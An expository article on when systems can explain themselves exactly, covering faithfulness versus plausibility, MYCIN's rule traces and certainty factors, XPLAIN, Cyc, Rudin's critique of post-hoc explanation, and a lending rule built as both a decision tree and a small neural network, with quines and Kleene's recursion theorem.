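# Exact and approximate self-explanation in symbolic programs and neural networks

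## What it means for a system to explain itself exactly

In computing, a self-explanation is an account of a system's operation that the system itself produces. For example, a loan program might print the rule it used to refuse an application, or a chatbot might follow its answer with a paragraph on how it got there. The loan program's explanation can be exactly right, because the printed rule is the rule the program ran. The chatbot's may be right, partly right or invented, and the reader can't tell which from the wording. Whether a self-explanation can be exact or only approximate depends on how the system is built and on which of two meanings of "exact" is intended.

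In *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, Bohlender and Köhl (2019) define explainability in two steps. Something is an explanation of an aspect X of a system, for a target group G, if working through it makes any representative member of G understand X. A system S is explainable by a means M if M can produce such an explanation. M may be a second program or an engineer who writes a manual. If M is S itself, they call the system self-explainable.

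Their running example is a car navigation system that sends the driver off the freeway and back on at the next junction because a traffic message has reported an accident on the stretch between. The message log contains the reason and would be enough for an engineer, but the average driver could not understand the log and needs an accident symbol on the map. By this definition, a system is explainable only with respect to a particular aspect and to a particular audience.

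Bohlender and Köhl also hold that an account that only makes people feel they understand explains nothing. In ordinary usage, people call a language model's account of how it works an explanation even when the account is made up. This looser usage is more useful for comparing systems, because we can then ask separately whether each explanation is true.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave that separate question its usual terms. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will tend to produce plausible ones, because its training rewarded plausibility, but nothing in that training makes them faithful. The worst kind of explanation may be one that is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi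 and Goldberg worry that a judge could read a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, find the attached explanation convincing, and mistake it for the model's real reasoning.

User studies do not show whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system than without it, because the nicer-looking highlights go with the correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decided. People also cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do that would not need the explanation.

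A rule-based program's explanation is easy to check against the trace, the ordered record of the steps the program took in that run. For a neural network, researchers rely on indirect tests instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models.

### Exact in steps, exact in outputs

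An explanation is exact in its steps when every reported step occurred as reported and no step is missing at the stated level of detail. For example, a till receipt lists each item in the order the cashier scanned it, with the price the till added. A description is exact in its outputs when it gives the same output as the system on every input in a stated set. A multiplication table matches a pocket calculator on every pair of whole numbers from 1 to 12, but it does not show how the calculator multiplies. An explanation is approximate if it differs from the system on some steps or inputs, or omits part of what caused the result.

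Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make nearly the same distinction for neural networks. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that the values it gives for each intermediate stage match those inside the network. Explanatory faithfulness is the stronger condition, and behavioural faithfulness does not guarantee it.

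He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, show that networks with the same behaviour can work differently inside. They trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest group of internal units that carried the answer by replacing the units' values with values from a different input and checking whether the output changed to match. The smallest group had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. They also constructed a pair of networks with identical input–output behaviour at a fixed delay, so no number of input–output trials at that delay can tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

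Both kinds of exactness are relative to a level of detail, so a claim of exactness can't be checked unless it names the level. A program's trace lists the instructions it executed and is considered exact even though it omits transistor voltages. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe an information-processing system: the problem it solves, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the physical machinery that carries them out. A trace is exact at the second level and does not describe the third. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision".

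### Modular, sequential and symbolic

Rule-based programs explain themselves easily because they tend to have three properties at once, and people often run the three together.

A symbolic system works on discrete, named items by explicit rules. If a program has an item called "income" and an outcome called "refuse", its explanation can use those names. A sequential system takes its steps one after another, which gives the explanation an order. A modular system consists of components (parts with defined inputs and outputs, such as a rule or a function) that affect one another only through defined connections. This lets separate explanations be joined. If one component turns x into y, another turns y into z, and nothing else passes between them, then explaining each component is enough to explain the pair.

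In practice, a system can have some of these properties without the others. A spreadsheet has named cells and self-contained formulas, but the order in which it recalculates them hardly matters to a reader. A program in which every rule may overwrite the same shared variables is symbolic and sequential but barely modular. Its trace of one run is still exact, but what a given rule will do next time depends on all the others. A typical neural network is sequential, since it computes layer after layer, and modular at that coarse scale, since each layer has defined inputs and outputs. It mostly lacks names for what passes between the layers.

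Names also matter because an item in a symbolic system keeps its meaning in new combinations. A system that can represent "dogs chase cats" can also represent "cats chase dogs". A reader who understands a rule in one case can therefore understand it in the next. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, point out that modern neural networks now recombine ideas in much the same way. This similarity in behaviour leaves open whether anything inside the networks works like a symbol.

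### What is inside a neural network

A neural network consists of units joined by links, each with a numerical weight. Training, or occasionally a designer, sets the weights in advance. When an input arrives, each unit multiplies the values coming into it by the weights on their links, adds them up and applies a simple function to the total to get its activation. Only the activations change from one input to the next.

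A very small network can show all of this. Take two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and suppose the output should be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Logicians call this function XOR, for "exclusive or". Two internal units, a and b, suffice:

- a = max(0, x + y)
- b = max(0, x + y − 1)
- output = a − 2b

When both inputs are 0, a, b and the output are all 0. When exactly one input is 1, a is 1, b is 0 and the output is 1. When both inputs are 1, a is 2, b is 1 and the output is 0.

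The "max(0, …)" part, which replaces negative totals with zero, is the non-linearity. Without it, the formulas reduce to 2 − x − y, a plain weighted sum, which wrongly gives 2 when both inputs are 0. No plain weighted sum can compute XOR, no matter how many layers are stacked. The non-linearity makes XOR computable, but it also makes explanation harder. Changing x from 0 to 1 raises the output when y is 0 and lowers it when y is 1, so x has no contribution independent of y.

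A designer chose these weights, so the units have obvious names: a counts the ones, and b responds only when both inputs are on. Units in a trained network come without such names. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that people choose how a network learns but not what it learns. The units can be hard to interpret even in a network that computes XOR. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two internal layers of three units each to compute XOR perfectly, then enumerated candidate explanations of it. Many different sub-networks reproduced the function without error, and each could be read as logic gates in several consistent ways. When they tested two rival algorithms by intervening on the network, both passed with perfect scores, so a description can be exact by the standards researchers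 currently use without being the only one.

Larger networks also use distributed representation, in which a pattern across many units carries a piece of information and each of those units helps carry other information too. Similarly, a screen pixel makes yellow by combining red and green light, and its red lamp also helps make purple and white. A report that one unit stood at 0.7 may therefore be true but give the reader almost no information. Language models can also represent more features than they have units, which researchers call superposition. The mixing is only partial, though, as Griffiths and colleagues describe specialised parts inside language models, such as ones that copy earlier text, which are often highly modular and recur across different tasks.

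An exact trace of a neural network is still possible. In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) observe that a network can always be explained completely by revealing all its operations and parameters. For ResNet, a widely used image classifier, that means listing about 50 million learned numbers and about 10 billion arithmetic operations for one picture. Reading one operation per second would take over 300 years. The full list would be exact in its steps at the level of arithmetic, but by Bohlender and Köhl's definition it would explain nothing to anyone. The difficulty with neural networks is therefore finding an exact description that a person can use.

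### Must an explanation of an opaque model be wrong?

The best-known argument that an opaque model cannot be explained exactly comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin criticizes the practice of building a second, simpler model to explain an opaque one. She argues that an explanation completely faithful to what the original computes would equal the original, so one could keep the explanation and discard the model. She adds that the original would then have been interpretable. An explanation of a truly opaque model must therefore be wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

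Rudin's second complaint is that a stand-in model can closely match a program's outputs but reach them by different steps, using different factors. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not use race at all, beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. She recommends using models that people can read in the first place, since these "provide their own explanations". Jacovi and Goldberg accept the aim but warn that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing.

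The complaint about steps seems right, but the argument about equality has a gap, because two descriptions can compute the same thing and differ greatly in length. For example, a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time performs about a thousand additions when n = 1,000. The formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same answer for every n with one addition, one multiplication and one halving. It matches the program's outputs exactly without being a copy of the program, and a schoolchild can read it.

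Rudin's bracketed remark partly answers this objection, since she could say that the program was interpretable all along. But that stretches "interpretable" to cover a model that nobody could read until someone found the short version. Her practical advice still holds, because anyone who has the short version should use it. Her claim that explanations "must be wrong" has to be weakened to say that they are wrong unless a shorter equivalent exists and someone finds it.

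Others have stated the strong claim without her qualification. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) presents it as a general principle that any explanation simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs, which the formula above contradicts. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) answers Rudin but accepts the same dilemma, in which a fully accurate explanation is as opaque as the model and a simplified one is partly false. A counting argument does show that most functions have no short description, because there are far fewer short descriptions than functions. But trained networks are not a random sample of all functions. They are fitted to data with regularities, so some may have short equivalents. Researchers turned a network for the video game Breakout back into code, which suggests that this is possible, but each network has to be examined individually.

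Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a model may not accurately describe the thing being modelled. *Evolving Explanations* (2026) reports on software that searches for formulas to fit data and on verbal descriptions of the formulas it finds. On one artificial dataset, some of the formulas fitted very badly, accounting for as little as 12% of the variation, yet 90% of the attempts to describe the formulas were faithful. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes the general point that a model can predict perfectly and have a perfectly faithful explanation, yet differ in structure from the thing it models.

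It helps to break any claim that a system explains itself into smaller questions. Did the account describe one run, the system's behaviour on a whole set of inputs, or its internal workings? Did the system produce the account, or did somebody studying the system from outside? Was the account exact in its steps or in its outputs, and at what level of detail? What did it leave out?

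## MYCIN, an expert system that answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on treating blood infections and meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain. Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and colleagues developed it at Stanford University in the 1970s. It was an early expert system, a program that applies rules of thumb from human specialists to individual cases. A doctor answered questions about the patient, and MYCIN then listed the organisms that might be responsible and recommended drugs against them.

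Instead of answering a question, the doctor could also type WHY to see the rule that had prompted it, or HOW to see the rules that had established an earlier conclusion. These explanations gave the program's steps exactly, so MYCIN is a good case for studying how much a reader can learn from an exact explanation.

### Rules, goals and certainty factors

Later versions of MYCIN had about 500 if-then rules. Each rule had one or more conditions, which the developers called clauses, and a conclusion. Most also had a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that indicated how strongly the clauses counted for or against the conclusion.

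MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, which means it started from a goal, such as identifying an organism, and worked back to the facts it needed. It tried every rule that could conclude something about the goal. If a clause in one of those rules depended on an unknown fact, finding that fact became a new goal, and MYCIN looked for rules that could settle it or asked the doctor. At any moment the program therefore had a stack of unfinished goals, each opened to settle the one before it.

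A consultation that appears in Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, shows this with three rules, slightly simplified here:

- Rule 003: if the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the organism resembles a known member of its family in one further respect, then it may be that member (0.9).
- Rule 037: if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen), and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, then it belongs to the family enterobacteriaceae (0.8).
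- Rule 027: under certain conditions, the organism is facultative (0.8).

MYCIN was trying to identify the organism. Rule 003 could help, but only once the organism's family was established, so finding the family became the next goal. Rule 037 could determine the family from the staining result, whether the organism was facultative, and where the patient caught the infection. The doctor had already given the staining result, and MYCIN had used Rule 027 to conclude that the organism was facultative. It had no rule for working out where the patient caught the infection, so it asked the doctor in question 15 of the consultation.

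Suppose the doctor replies that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. MYCIN takes the lowest certainty factor among the clauses of Rule 037 and multiplies it by the rule's factor, which is 0.8. If the doctor was certain of everything else, the lowest is the 0.8 for "facultative", and the conclusion gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

Several rules may support the same conclusion. When two positive factors a and b do so, MYCIN combines them with the formula

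CF = a + b(1 − a).

If a second rule supported the same family with a factor of 0.5, the total would rise by half the gap between 0.64 and 1 (complete certainty), to 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.82. The order of the two rules doesn't affect the total, which can never exceed 1.

### Going up with WHY and down with HOW

When MYCIN asked question 15 of the consultation, the doctor typed WHY. MYCIN restated this as a question about why it was important to determine whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital. It then replied that the answer would help determine the organism's family, and printed Rule 037 in English. The printout separated the three clauses MYCIN had already established from the one it was asking about, and gave the conclusion that would follow if that one were also true.

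When the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN explained why the family mattered by printing Rule 003, which needed the family to find the identity. Each further WHY moved up one goal in the stack until it reached the top. Clancey writes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, that the program interpreted WHY as "In what rule does this goal appear, and what goal does the rule conclude ..."

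HOW goes in the opposite direction. MYCIN numbered every clause it printed, so the doctor could type HOW 1.3 to ask how it had established that the organism was facultative. MYCIN replied that Rule 027 had given 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (unable to grow in the presence of oxygen). When the doctor asked HOW about the staining result, MYCIN replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question. A chain of HOWs always ends at something a person told the program or at a rule with nothing further beneath it.

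MYCIN could produce these replies because it kept a record called the history tree. Whenever it opened a goal, it added an entry listing the rules it tried, whether each one succeeded, and why any failed. If a rule opened another goal, that goal went under the rule's entry. The program answered WHY by reading the entry above the current one, and HOW by reading the entries for the fact in question.

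MYCIN generated its English text from the rules themselves. It stored each rule as a list in the programming language LISP. The rule interpreter, the part of the program that applied the rules, ran this list, and a translator turned the same list into English. All the rules used the same 60 or so basic functions, and the developers wrote a short English template for each function. They did not have to write a description of each rule, so no separate description could become out of date when somebody changed the rule.

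After a consultation, the doctor could ask broader questions, including why something had not happened. In one example, a doctor asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus. MYCIN found the only rule that could have concluded streptococcus, Rule 033, and reported that it had not tried this rule because one clause required a round organism and this organism was a rod. Another doctor asked how MYCIN knew that an organism was *E. coli*. MYCIN listed three rules with the running total after each: 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74. A reader who knows the formula can work out the last rule's contribution, b, from 0.55 + b × 0.45 = 0.74, which gives b ≈ 0.42.

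These answers report MYCIN's steps exactly at the level of rules. They cite the rules that MYCIN ran and the values it used, but a printed rule doesn't show whether every clause was needed for the decision. The explanation program relied on programmers' knowledge of how the rule interpreter selects rules, rather than reading the interpreter's code. Scott and colleagues describe how programmers built this knowledge into "specialists", small routines that each answer one type of question. If somebody had changed the interpreter without updating the specialists, MYCIN would still have quoted genuine rules, but it could have given a wrong explanation of why it had skipped a rule.

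### Rules without reasons

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in 1975 and later built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. He expected to be able to teach with MYCIN's explanations as they were, and was surprised by how little they helped students. The explanations could show which rule applied, but students also wanted to know why the rule was correct.

Clancey illustrates the problem with a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under 8. The reason for the rule is that the drug binds to calcium in growing bones and teeth (chelation) and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN did not contain this reason. When asked why it had rejected tetracycline, it could only cite the patient's age and the rule. That answer completely and correctly described what the program did, because the program did not reason about teeth.

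This omission didn't affect routine cases, where the steps between age and advice are always the same, but it mattered in unusual ones. A doctor who knows about the risk to the teeth can decide to break the rule when the infection might kill the child and no other drug will work. MYCIN could not make that decision, and a doctor who had only its explanation would have no basis for making it. Wallis and Shortliffe give a similar example, a rule that recommends carbenicillin with a second type of antibiotic but does not mention that the two drugs work better together.

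Clancey found two difficulties with adding the missing reasons. First, the doctors often could not explain why the rules they had written were correct, or gave slow and tentative explanations that did not seem to match the steps they actually followed. Second, justifications have no natural end. Explaining the tetracycline rule leads to the chemistry of chelation, and from there to the theory of chemical bonds. The right place to stop depends on what the reader already knows.

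A justification can also satisfy a reader without being true. Teachers long told medical students that low glucose in the fluid around the brain indicates bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. Biologists have since discredited this explanation, but it remains a good way to remember the rule. It is plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. Including it in MYCIN's printouts would have made them more convincing but no more accurate.

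In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that in the 1970s the team thought of a rule's explanation as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. He had since come to see it as a rationale that somebody constructs afterward, which helps later readers interpret and improve the rule but does not prove it correct.

### Strategy in the order of clauses

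MYCIN also left out the reasons for doing things in a particular order. Rule 535 connects alcoholism with two kinds of bacteria. Its clauses are, in order:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

The order of conditions joined by "and" makes no difference in logic, but it mattered in MYCIN because the program tested a rule's clauses from first to last and opened a goal for each unknown fact. The first and third clauses made it establish that the patient had meningitis before it considered which type. The fourth clause, which required the patient to be over 17, kept it from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic and was not itself evidence for either kind of bacteria.

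The people who wrote the rule knew all this, but they couldn't record it because MYCIN's rule language treated every clause alike. If a doctor asked why the patient's age mattered, MYCIN would print Rule 535, in which age looked like one more piece of medical evidence. Every step in that explanation occurred as reported, but most readers would get the wrong idea of what the age clause was for.

Clancey also found the reverse problem, where the order looked meaningful but wasn't. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order people had typed them in. In one consultation it asked whether the patient lived in crowded conditions and then whether he was an alcoholic. A student might look for a medical reason for that sequence, but there was none. The trace recorded both kinds of order accurately, but a reader couldn't tell from it which kind was which.

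Clancey addressed this problem with a new system, NEOMYCIN, which kept strategy separate from medical facts. One of its strategic rules was "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them", and a separate classification of diseases listed the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. This separation made it possible to explain the strategy in general terms. To build NEOMYCIN, Clancey's team spent many hours with the original authors working out what each clause was for. The new strategic rules had the same gap, because the system did not record why some of them were in a particular order.

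### XPLAIN and the record of how a program came about

William Swartout (1983) observed that the justifications are missing because people use them when they write a program and then leave them out of the code. An explanation that only translates the code into English therefore can't include them. In *XPLAIN*, he instead had a second program write the advice program and record how it did so.

The test case was a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is dangerous in slightly excessive amounts. XPLAIN started from a domain model and a set of domain principles. The domain model contained medical facts, for example that low potassium and digitalis both make the heart muscle more prone to fire on its own, which can lead to a fatal loss of rhythm. The domain principles were general methods. One was roughly that if a finding increases a danger that the drug also increases,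 the program should check for that finding and lower the dose if it is present.

An automatic programmer then broke the goal of giving the drug into smaller and smaller steps. Wherever a principle matched facts in the domain model, the programmer used it to generate code. Potassium fitted the principle above, so the finished program checked potassium and reduced the dose if the level was low. XPLAIN kept the whole structure of goals, principles and facts from which it had derived the code.

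When the finished program asked for the patient's potassium level and the user asked why, XPLAIN could look up that derivation. It replied that it was trying to anticipate digitalis toxicity, described the effect that low potassium and digitalis share, and said it would therefore lower the dose. MYCIN's approach would have produced only the statement about lowering the dose.

Unlike Clancey's later rationales, this kind of justification is faithful, because the facts and principle it cites produced the code. Like a trace, it is exact, but it describes how the program was written rather than a single run. It does not guarantee that the facts are true. If the domain model contained the story about bacteria eating glucose, XPLAIN would give it as the reason for a rule, and this would still be a correct report of how it derived the rule.

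XPLAIN's main drawback is that an expert must first supply the causes behind each recommendation as well as the recommendations, and must state the general principles precisely enough for a program to apply them. Swartout used XPLAIN to rebuild major parts of an existing digitalis program, in an area of medicine where the causes were well understood. Clancey's experience suggests that many of MYCIN's rules would have been harder to rebuild this way, because their authors could not say why they worked. Even in principle, XPLAIN cannot justify everything, because every derivation starts from some facts and principles for which it has no further reason.

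### Exact arithmetic with rough numbers

Certainty factors are a separate problem. When MYCIN reported 0.74 for *E. coli*, it had computed that number correctly from the factors in its rules. But 0.74 is not the probability of *E. coli*, which is what most readers would want to know.

One reason is that the factors mixed several things. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in the project's own book, some came from published statistics on disease, but most combined the likelihood of a diagnosis with the importance of acting on it. For burn patients, the rules gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, which is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics, so that the program would be sure to consider it. A factor could also reflect how much the rule's author trusted the rule. MYCIN printed only a single number, and nobody could tell from it how much each of these had contributed.

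Another reason is that a certainty factor measures a change in belief. Adams gives an example with two diagnoses in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*. Evidence raises the probability of the first from 0.8 to 0.9 and of the second from 0.2 to 0.8. By the original definition, the first has a certainty factor of 0.5, because the evidence closed half of the gap between 0.8 and 1. The second has a factor of 0.75, because it closed three quarters of the gap between 0.2 and 1. A program that ranks diagnoses by certainty factor would therefore put the second first, even though it is less probable.

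The combining formula also introduces errors because it treats every rule as independent evidence. *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands of people had died in the Chernobyl nuclear disaster. If each report had a factor of 0.5, the formula would give 0.75 after two reports and 0.875 after three. It would give the same results if all three had copied a single telephone interview, even though the second and third reports should then add almost nothing.

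Heckerman traces this error to modularity. Given a strictly logical rule, "if A then B", and the fact A, a program can conclude B no matter how it learned A or what else it knows. Rules with uncertain conclusions don't work this way. Suppose a program has a rule that a ringing alarm is evidence of a burglary, and it learns from the radio of an earthquake, which probably set the alarm off. Its belief in the alarm should go up and its belief in a burglary should go down, but if it applies the burglary rule regardless, it will raise both. MYCIN's certainty factors were correct only if its rules did not interact in such ways, even though the rules looked like separate components that a reader could understand one at a time. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe recommend an alternative based on probability theory that represents these dependencies explicitly.

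An early change to MYCIN shows how little the trace reveals about errors of this kind. The original version added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine rules in favour might give a total of 0.999, and a single rule against, with a factor of 0.8, would reduce it to 0.199. MYCIN ignored anything below 0.2, so one opposing rule could cancel any amount of support. In about 1977 the developers changed the formula, and the same evidence gave 0.99. A trace of either version would have recorded its steps exactly, although the two versions reached opposite conclusions about the same patient.

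Clancey and a colleague, Greg Cooper, also tested how much the numbers mattered in practice. They reran ten meningitis cases after rounding all the factors in the rules to coarser scales. When they allowed only the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the list of organisms changed in five cases, but the recommended treatment changed in only one. When they allowed only 0, 1/2 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. The treatments were stable largely because one drug often works against many organisms. Adams adds that MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short, which left little room for errors to build up.

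Ten cases is a small sample, but the results suggest that the roughness of the factors did little harm to MYCIN's advice. That doesn't make the factors better explanations, since a doctor who read 0.74 as a probability would have misunderstood it even when the treatment was right.

### When a correct trace is too long

MYCIN's short chains of reasoning also made its explanations easier to follow. WHY and HOW revealed one step at a time, and a doctor could reach the top of the stack in a few commands. But some individual rules were hard to understand. Rule 500 infers the type of meningitis from the amount of protein in the fluid around the brain. It uses a table with five ranges of values, each with separate certainty factors for bacterial, viral, fungal and tubercular infection. Clancey reports that an expert summarized it by saying that a value below 40 made him think of viruses, and a value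 above 100 of bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis. This summary is much easier to use, but it only approximates the rule because it omits the middle range and all the certainty factors.

Longer chains make this much worse. Suppose that every rule has three clauses and that another rule establishes each clause. A conclusion that rests on four levels of rules depends on 40 rule applications, and one that rests on eight levels depends on 3,280. Following a single path through the eight levels would still take only seven HOW commands, but checking the whole conclusion would mean reading all 3,280 applications, unless many were repeats. With an interactive trace, it is therefore easy to examine one doubtful step but much harder to establish that there are no bad steps.

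Doug Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to write down common-sense knowledge in formal logic, and its knowledge base is many thousands of times larger than MYCIN's. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2023) make the boldest claim about long traces, which is that even long arguments from such a system can be trustworthy and interpretable. They write that the full line of reasoning is always available, and that one can document and audit where the knowledge behind each step came from. By contrast, they describe the results of language models as unpredictable and uninterpretable.

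The design of Cyc supports the first part of the claim. Like MYCIN, Cyc reaches conclusions by applying stored statements, so it can record which ones it used. A record of who entered each statement improves on MYCIN's traces, because readers can see whom to ask about a doubtful one. Both kinds of record remain possible as the number of statements grows.

Lenat and Marcus offer much less evidence that people can audit the result. Their paper explains how Cyc works and gives examples, but it reports no experiment in which outsiders looked for mistakes in long chains of reasoning, only some of which contained any. Outside researchers can't easily run one, because Cycorp, which develops Cyc, keeps most of the knowledge base private. Cyc also weighs arguments for and against a conclusion where its knowledge allows exceptions, so an auditor would have to check the losing arguments as well as the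 winning ones and consider whether any were missing.

Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that reasoning in a logic as expressive as English is normally far too slow. Cyc deals with this by using many specialised reasoning modules, each handling one kind of problem efficiently. If a module's result enters the record as a single step, the record is exact at the level of modules but does not show what happened inside them. Expanding those steps would let an auditor check more of the reasoning, but it would also make the record longer.

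Clancey's criticism applies to Cyc as well. Provenance can show who entered a statement and when, and perhaps which textbook it came from, but not whether the statement is true or whether its terms mean what a reader takes them to mean. MYCIN could name *E. coli* as the cause of an infection and trace that conclusion back through every rule, although its knowledge base contained no statement that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

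## One lending rule built as a decision tree and as a neural network

MYCIN existed only as a rule-based program, so we can't tell from MYCIN alone how much of its ability to explain itself came from being built out of rules. A simple lending rule allows a comparison because it is easy to build both as a decision tree and as a neural network. Suppose a bank approves a loan if at least two of three factors are good: the applicant's income, the collateral (property the bank can take if the borrower stops paying) and the credit history. Each factor counts as 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad, so the bank approves the loan when their sum, s, is 2 or 3.

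A decision tree applies one test at a time, and each result leads either to another test or to a decision. This tree tests income, then collateral, then history, and stops when further tests can't change the answer:

- If income and collateral are both good, approve.
- If income and collateral are both bad, refuse.
- If one is good and the other is bad, test history. Approve if it is good and refuse if it is bad.

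The last case covers two branches, so the tree has six endings, or leaves.

The neural network has two hidden units, which are units between the inputs and the output:

- h1 = max(0, s − 1)
- h2 = max(0, s − 2)
- output = h1 − h2

An output of 1 means approve and 0 means refuse.

| s | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The tree and the network give the same decision for all eight possible applicants, so each exactly describes the other's outputs. Any difference in how well they can explain themselves must come from how they work inside.

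### Can it state its own code?

Programmers call a program that prints its own source code a quine, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. Writing one looks impossible at first, because a program that contained a copy of itself would need another copy inside that copy, and so on forever. The solution is to use the same text twice, once as an instruction and once as quoted material. This English instruction reproduces itself when somebody follows it:

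> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

The lending tree can do the same. The program below adds it to a two-line quine from Chang and Lipson's *Neural Network Quine* (2018), written in the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\ndef decide(i, c, h): return (c or h) if i else (c and h)\ndef source(): return s %% s'
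def decide(i, c, h): return (c or h) if i else (c and h)
def source(): return s % s
```

The second line is the tree. If income (i) is good, at least one of the other two factors must also be good, and if income is bad, both must be. Python evaluates "or" and "and" from left to right and stops once the result is determined, so it makes the same tests as the tree in the same order. The first line stores a template of the whole program (here s is the template's name, not the sum), with a gap marked %r where the template belongs. The function in the third line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template, producing an exact copy of all three lines.

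The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that this trick works in any general-purpose programming language, a result known as his recursion theorem. For any program g that takes a piece of code x and an ordinary input y, there is a program e such that e(y) = g(e, y) for every y. So e can do anything with its own code that g can do with code it receives as input.

The proof constructs e in three steps:

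1. Write a routine fix(p, x) that takes a two-input program p and a value x, and returns a one-input program in which x is already filled in as p's first input.
2. Write a program d that takes x and y and computes g(fix(x, x), y).
3. Let e = fix(d, d).

Running e on y means running d on d and y, so e(y) = d(d, y) = g(fix(d, d), y) = g(e, y). Here d is the template, and fix(d, d) pastes the template into itself. In the lending program, g(x, y) returns x when y is a request for the code and applies the tree to y when y is an applicant.

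A quine reproduces its code exactly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can read the result. A deliberately scrambled program can print itself just as accurately. The printout also leaves out the Python interpreter, much as MYCIN's printed rules left out the rule interpreter. The ability to self-print comes from the programming language, so the tree alone can't do it, because its only outputs are "approve" and "refuse".

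The bare network can't output all its own numbers at once either. Its six input weights, two constants (−1 and −2) and two output weights make ten numbers, but it outputs only one number at a time. Adding outputs doesn't help because, as *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) points out, every extra output needs at least one extra weight.

Chang and Lipson tried to get around this by asking their network for one of its 20,100 weights at a time. The input was a list of 20,100 digits, all 0 except for a 1 at the position of the requested weight, and the output was meant to be that weight's value. But connecting such a long list to the first layer takes far more weights than the network could output, so they filled those connections with fixed random numbers and left them out of the task. With 100 units in the first layer, the omitted part contains about two million numbers, a hundred times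 as many as the network was meant to output.

The error is the sum of the squared differences between the real weights and the values the network outputs for them. It was 90.16 before training and 32.10 after 100 rounds of ordinary training. Ordinary training is difficult here because every adjustment to the weights also changes the right answers. Repeatedly overwriting the weights with the network's own outputs, and training briefly in between, reduced the error to 0.86, or typically about 0.0065 per weight.

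A true quine would have an error of zero. A network whose weights are all zero achieves this trivially, and overwriting the weights without any training led straight to that network. Chang and Lipson argue that their best network was a real solution because its weights were of ordinary size.

Learning its own weights also took up capacity that the network could have used for other tasks. When Chang and Lipson trained a similar network both to report its weights and to classify handwritten digits, it classified 90.41% of the digits correctly, compared with 96.33% for an identical network that learned only the digits. Its reports of its own weights also became less accurate as training continued. A quine doesn't have this problem because it copies its template instead of learning it.

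The host program that runs a neural network has the weights in memory and can print them exactly, which takes one line of code for the lending network. But the host produces this description without any contribution from the network, and would print random, untrained weights just as accurately. In Bohlender and Köhl's terms, the network is explainable by means of its host, and only the two together are self-explainable. The same is true of the tree, which also needs a program around it to print its tests.

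### Can it trace one run?

For an applicant with good income, bad collateral and good history, written (1, 0, 1), the tree's trace is "income good, collateral bad, history good, approve". The network's trace is "s = 2, h1 = 1, h2 = 0, output 1". Both traces give the exact steps, and they are equally short.

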